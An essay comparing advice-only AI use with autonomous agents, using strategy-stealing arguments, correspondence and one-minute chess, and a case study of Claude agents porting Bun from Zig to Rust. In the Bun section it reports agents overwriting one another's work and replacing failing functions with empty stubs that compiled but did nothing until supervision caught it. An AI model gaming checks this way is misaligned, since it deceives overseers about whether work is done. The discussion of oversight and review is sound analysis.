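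Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that if people can make their AI aligned, it can copy an unaligned AI's strategy exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account. An advice-only actor's AI can't do this, because it can explain the strategy but can't use the account. For such an actor, the assumption also requires that people can take each step before the opportunity for it disappears. "The Strategy-Stealing Assumption" lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, but human delay is not one of them.

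Money helps an advice-only actor meet that condition only in some cases. If a rival's agents profit by negotiating 1,000 separate contracts in a year, the actor can hire enough negotiators to do the same. But hiring won't help if the agents profit by reacting to each of 1,000 price changes within a millisecond, because people can't react that fast, even if they understand the strategy perfectly.

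An advice-only actor also has a problem when people can't understand the strategy. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Wei Dai argues that people may be unable to copy a complex or subtle plan, and that an AI that respects its users' mistaken preferences will do worse than one that overrides them. Better explanations would help with this, but not with delay in millisecond trades. If Barak and Edelman are right that long-range strategies that can't be explained are worth little, delay is a more serious obstacle than people's failure to understand.

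Christiano also points out that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority from using that strategy. For example, an exchange that delays every order stops fast traders from exploiting their speed.

### Chess by post and chess in a minute

Chess is a useful test of these positions because organisers can change the time limit and keep the rules the same. According to *Modeling the Centaur*, teams of people and engines did better than the best engines alone in a set of tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The players reported that they had identified what they could do better than the engine, even though it was stronger overall.

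That advantage shrank as engines improved. Gwern reports that from around 2007, mistakes by the human players increasingly decided games between teams, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Both accounts can be true, because a team can beat an engine playing alone and still lose to another team through a human mistake. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament for such teams since the engine AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the humans would be superfluous.

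Correspondence chess is still played, and The Spectator explains that players may use engines freely and think about a move for days or even weeks. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the result of the 33rd world championship final, which lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. The 17 players drew 126 of their 136 games. The other ten games had a winner only because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the tournament, and ten players now share the title.

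The next final looks the same so far. By August 2026 the players had finished 54% of its 105 games, all of them draws, according to the following year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026). That makes about 183 games in a row that nobody won by better play. If each game were an independent trial, the true rate of such wins would very probably be below 2%, although the unfinished games may be the ones most likely to have a winner.

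According to Nickel (2025), *Not all draws are the same*, about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments are drawn. To separate the players, organisers began testing a new scoring system in November 2025. It splits the points for some draws 3–1 in favour of the side with more material on the board.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final in 2022, believes the person still adds something. In American Chess Magazine's *Human champion of computer chess* (2023), Edwards recommends openings that fix the pawns in place and leave room for long manoeuvres, even when the engine rates the position as exactly equal. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) gives an example from that final, in which Edwards chose the opening partly because the opponent had handled it inaccurately before. The podcast Back in America describes a plan of this kind that took months and moved a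 single pawn.

Edwards also warns that human preferences do harm, since playing a favourite defence, the Kan Sicilian, now risks a loss in correspondence chess. By one account, Edwards finished first in that final partly because an opponent gave away a knight for nothing. The players in the next final could also manoeuvre for months, but none of them won a game by doing so. Any contribution the person still makes must be very small, at least against opponents who also consult strong engines.

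These finals don't include engines that play alone, so they don't directly test advice against autonomy. But engines playing each other also draw so often that the organisers of their best-known championship start games from unbalanced positions to get more wins. An engine alone would therefore probably draw with a correspondence champion too. If a player has five days for a move, an hour of human thought takes less than 1% of that time.

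In a chess game that gives each player one minute in total, a person who plays an engine's recommended moves by hand would lose to an engine that plays directly. If the person takes two seconds to read each recommendation and play it on the board, they run out of time on move 30, even if their engine needs no time to think. An opposing engine that takes a tenth of a second per move has used three seconds by then. It can win without playing better chess, as long as it avoids checkmate for 30 moves.

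Advice-only players look more competitive in chess than they would in most strategic contests, because strong engines make so few mistakes that extra strength no longer wins games, and a draw is a good result. In business, a company that makes no mistakes can still lose its customers to one with a better product, and there is no limit on how good a product can become.

### What one engineer and 64 agents did in 11 days

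Software work has no such limit, so it shows what an advice-only actor gives up. Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate it from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The agents turned 535,496 lines of Zig into about a million lines of Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

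Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started them on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once.

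The first complete draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked. The agents spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then every failure in Bun's test suite. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at ordinary prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so both had reason to present the project favourably, though anyone can download and try the result.

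In an advice-only version of the project, the same AI would have written the code, but people would have applied each change and started each test. The agents made 6,502 commits, or saved changes. In the table, a person is assumed to work 2,000 hours a year and read 300 lines of code an hour.

| What people do | Human work | Time for three engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Write everything by hand | 6,000 hours | 1 year |
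| Read every line that the AI wrote | 3,400 hours | 28 weeks |
| Spend ten minutes on each commit | 1,100 hours | 9 weeks |

Advice alone could have cut a year's work without AI to about nine weeks, if ten minutes per commit were enough. The supervised agents were still almost six times as fast, with one engineer instead of three.

A richer organisation could close the gap by hiring. Thirteen people working eight hours every day could get through 1,100 hours of work in 11 days. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $110,000, raising the project's cost by two-thirds. But that assumes the work arrives evenly. In the busiest hour the agents made 695 commits, about one every five seconds, and 116 people would have been needed to keep up.

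The agents' advantage was their rate of output, not quick reactions to a rival. An advice-only firm produces less because people have to handle thousands of steps, as in the earlier approvals calculation.

### Approving the plan instead of each step

Sumner organised the port into about 50 workflows, each a repeating cycle of work and review. If approving one took an hour, a person could approve them all in about 50 hours, less than 5% of the time needed to handle every commit. Approving plans therefore recovers nearly all the lost speed, but the agents still act without approval of each step. An organisation that works this way is no longer an advice-only actor, unless an ordinary program does the work under the conditions for standing rules. For Bun, an AI could have written a fixed translation program for people to inspect and run. That program would probably have left many of the harder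 decisions about memory unresolved.

Somebody also had to watch the agents carry out the plan. About two minutes after they started on the full set of files, they began to set aside and overwrite one another's work. Sumner told them to stop using the commands responsible. Later, when the agents were trying to make the program compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the problem stopped within hours. Somebody who approved the original plan and came back 11 days later might have found a program that compiled but didn't work.

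Nobody could have read a million lines in that time, so Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks and is written in a language that the port didn't affect. Engineers had built it to test the old version, so the agents could not pass by writing easier tests, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped. Sumner also read a lot of the new code alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real faults.

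This supports Barak and Edelman's point that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. But the checks missed 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost identical in both languages. In Zig, the program always carried out an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check in the code. In Rust, the compiler deleted the whole check, including the instruction, from the version that customers use, so only the version that developers use for testing worked. Two AI reviewers had looked at every file without catching the fault, and a person comparing the two lines could easily have missed it too.

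Most strategic plans have no test suite. A government that approves an AI's ten-year industrial policy can't run a million checks on it overnight, so it has to rely on the AI's summary. As Gwern notes, a summary may leave out a drawback people would have cared about. Gwern also expects people to check less as they come to trust the tool, and to lose the skill of doing the work themselves, like drivers who follow a navigation system everywhere.

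A small drop in attention can matter a lot when a plan has many parts. Suppose a plan has 50 parts, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. If reviewers catch nine flaws in ten, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5%. If trust makes them careless and they catch only half, the chance rises to about 22%. A second AI can help, but it may miss the same flaws as the first.

An organisation can keep its ability to check a plan by splitting it into stages with measurable results, as an AI adviser would. It might approve one factory and compare its costs with the forecast before approving nine more. The pause takes time, so a rival that approves all ten at once will be ahead if the forecast was right, but will have made the same mistake ten times if it was wrong.

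### When the advice-only actor wins, draws or loses

An advice-only actor whose AI is as good as its rival's loses any fast contest it can't avoid. It also tends to lose slow contests made up of thousands of short steps that depend on one another, where hiring more people doesn't help. If gains compound, as in an hourly feedback loop, delaying makes its position worse.

A draw is likely when both sides can reach the best available result before human delay matters. This may happen outside chess when a customer sets a fixed standard and rewards nothing beyond it. If two firms have a year to design a bridge that carries a given load at a regulated price, a firm whose AI finishes in a week gains little over a firm whose people take two months.

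To win, the advice-only actor needs an advantage that its rival's agents cannot quickly reproduce, such as a larger budget, existing factories or allies who trust its leaders. It also needs enough time to use that advantage and a way to tell good advice from bad. In the Bun example, a firm with twice its rival's budget could have paid for both the AI and the thirteen reviewers, with about $55,000 left over. A coalition that controls most of the world's advanced chips could refuse to supply them for a rival's agents, provided it acts before the rival can make its own.

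Rivals that use autonomous agents may lose some of their advantage to accidents. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. But an advice-only actor can't arrange for such a failure when it needs one, and it will suffer too if the agents run something it depends on, such as a power grid or a bank.
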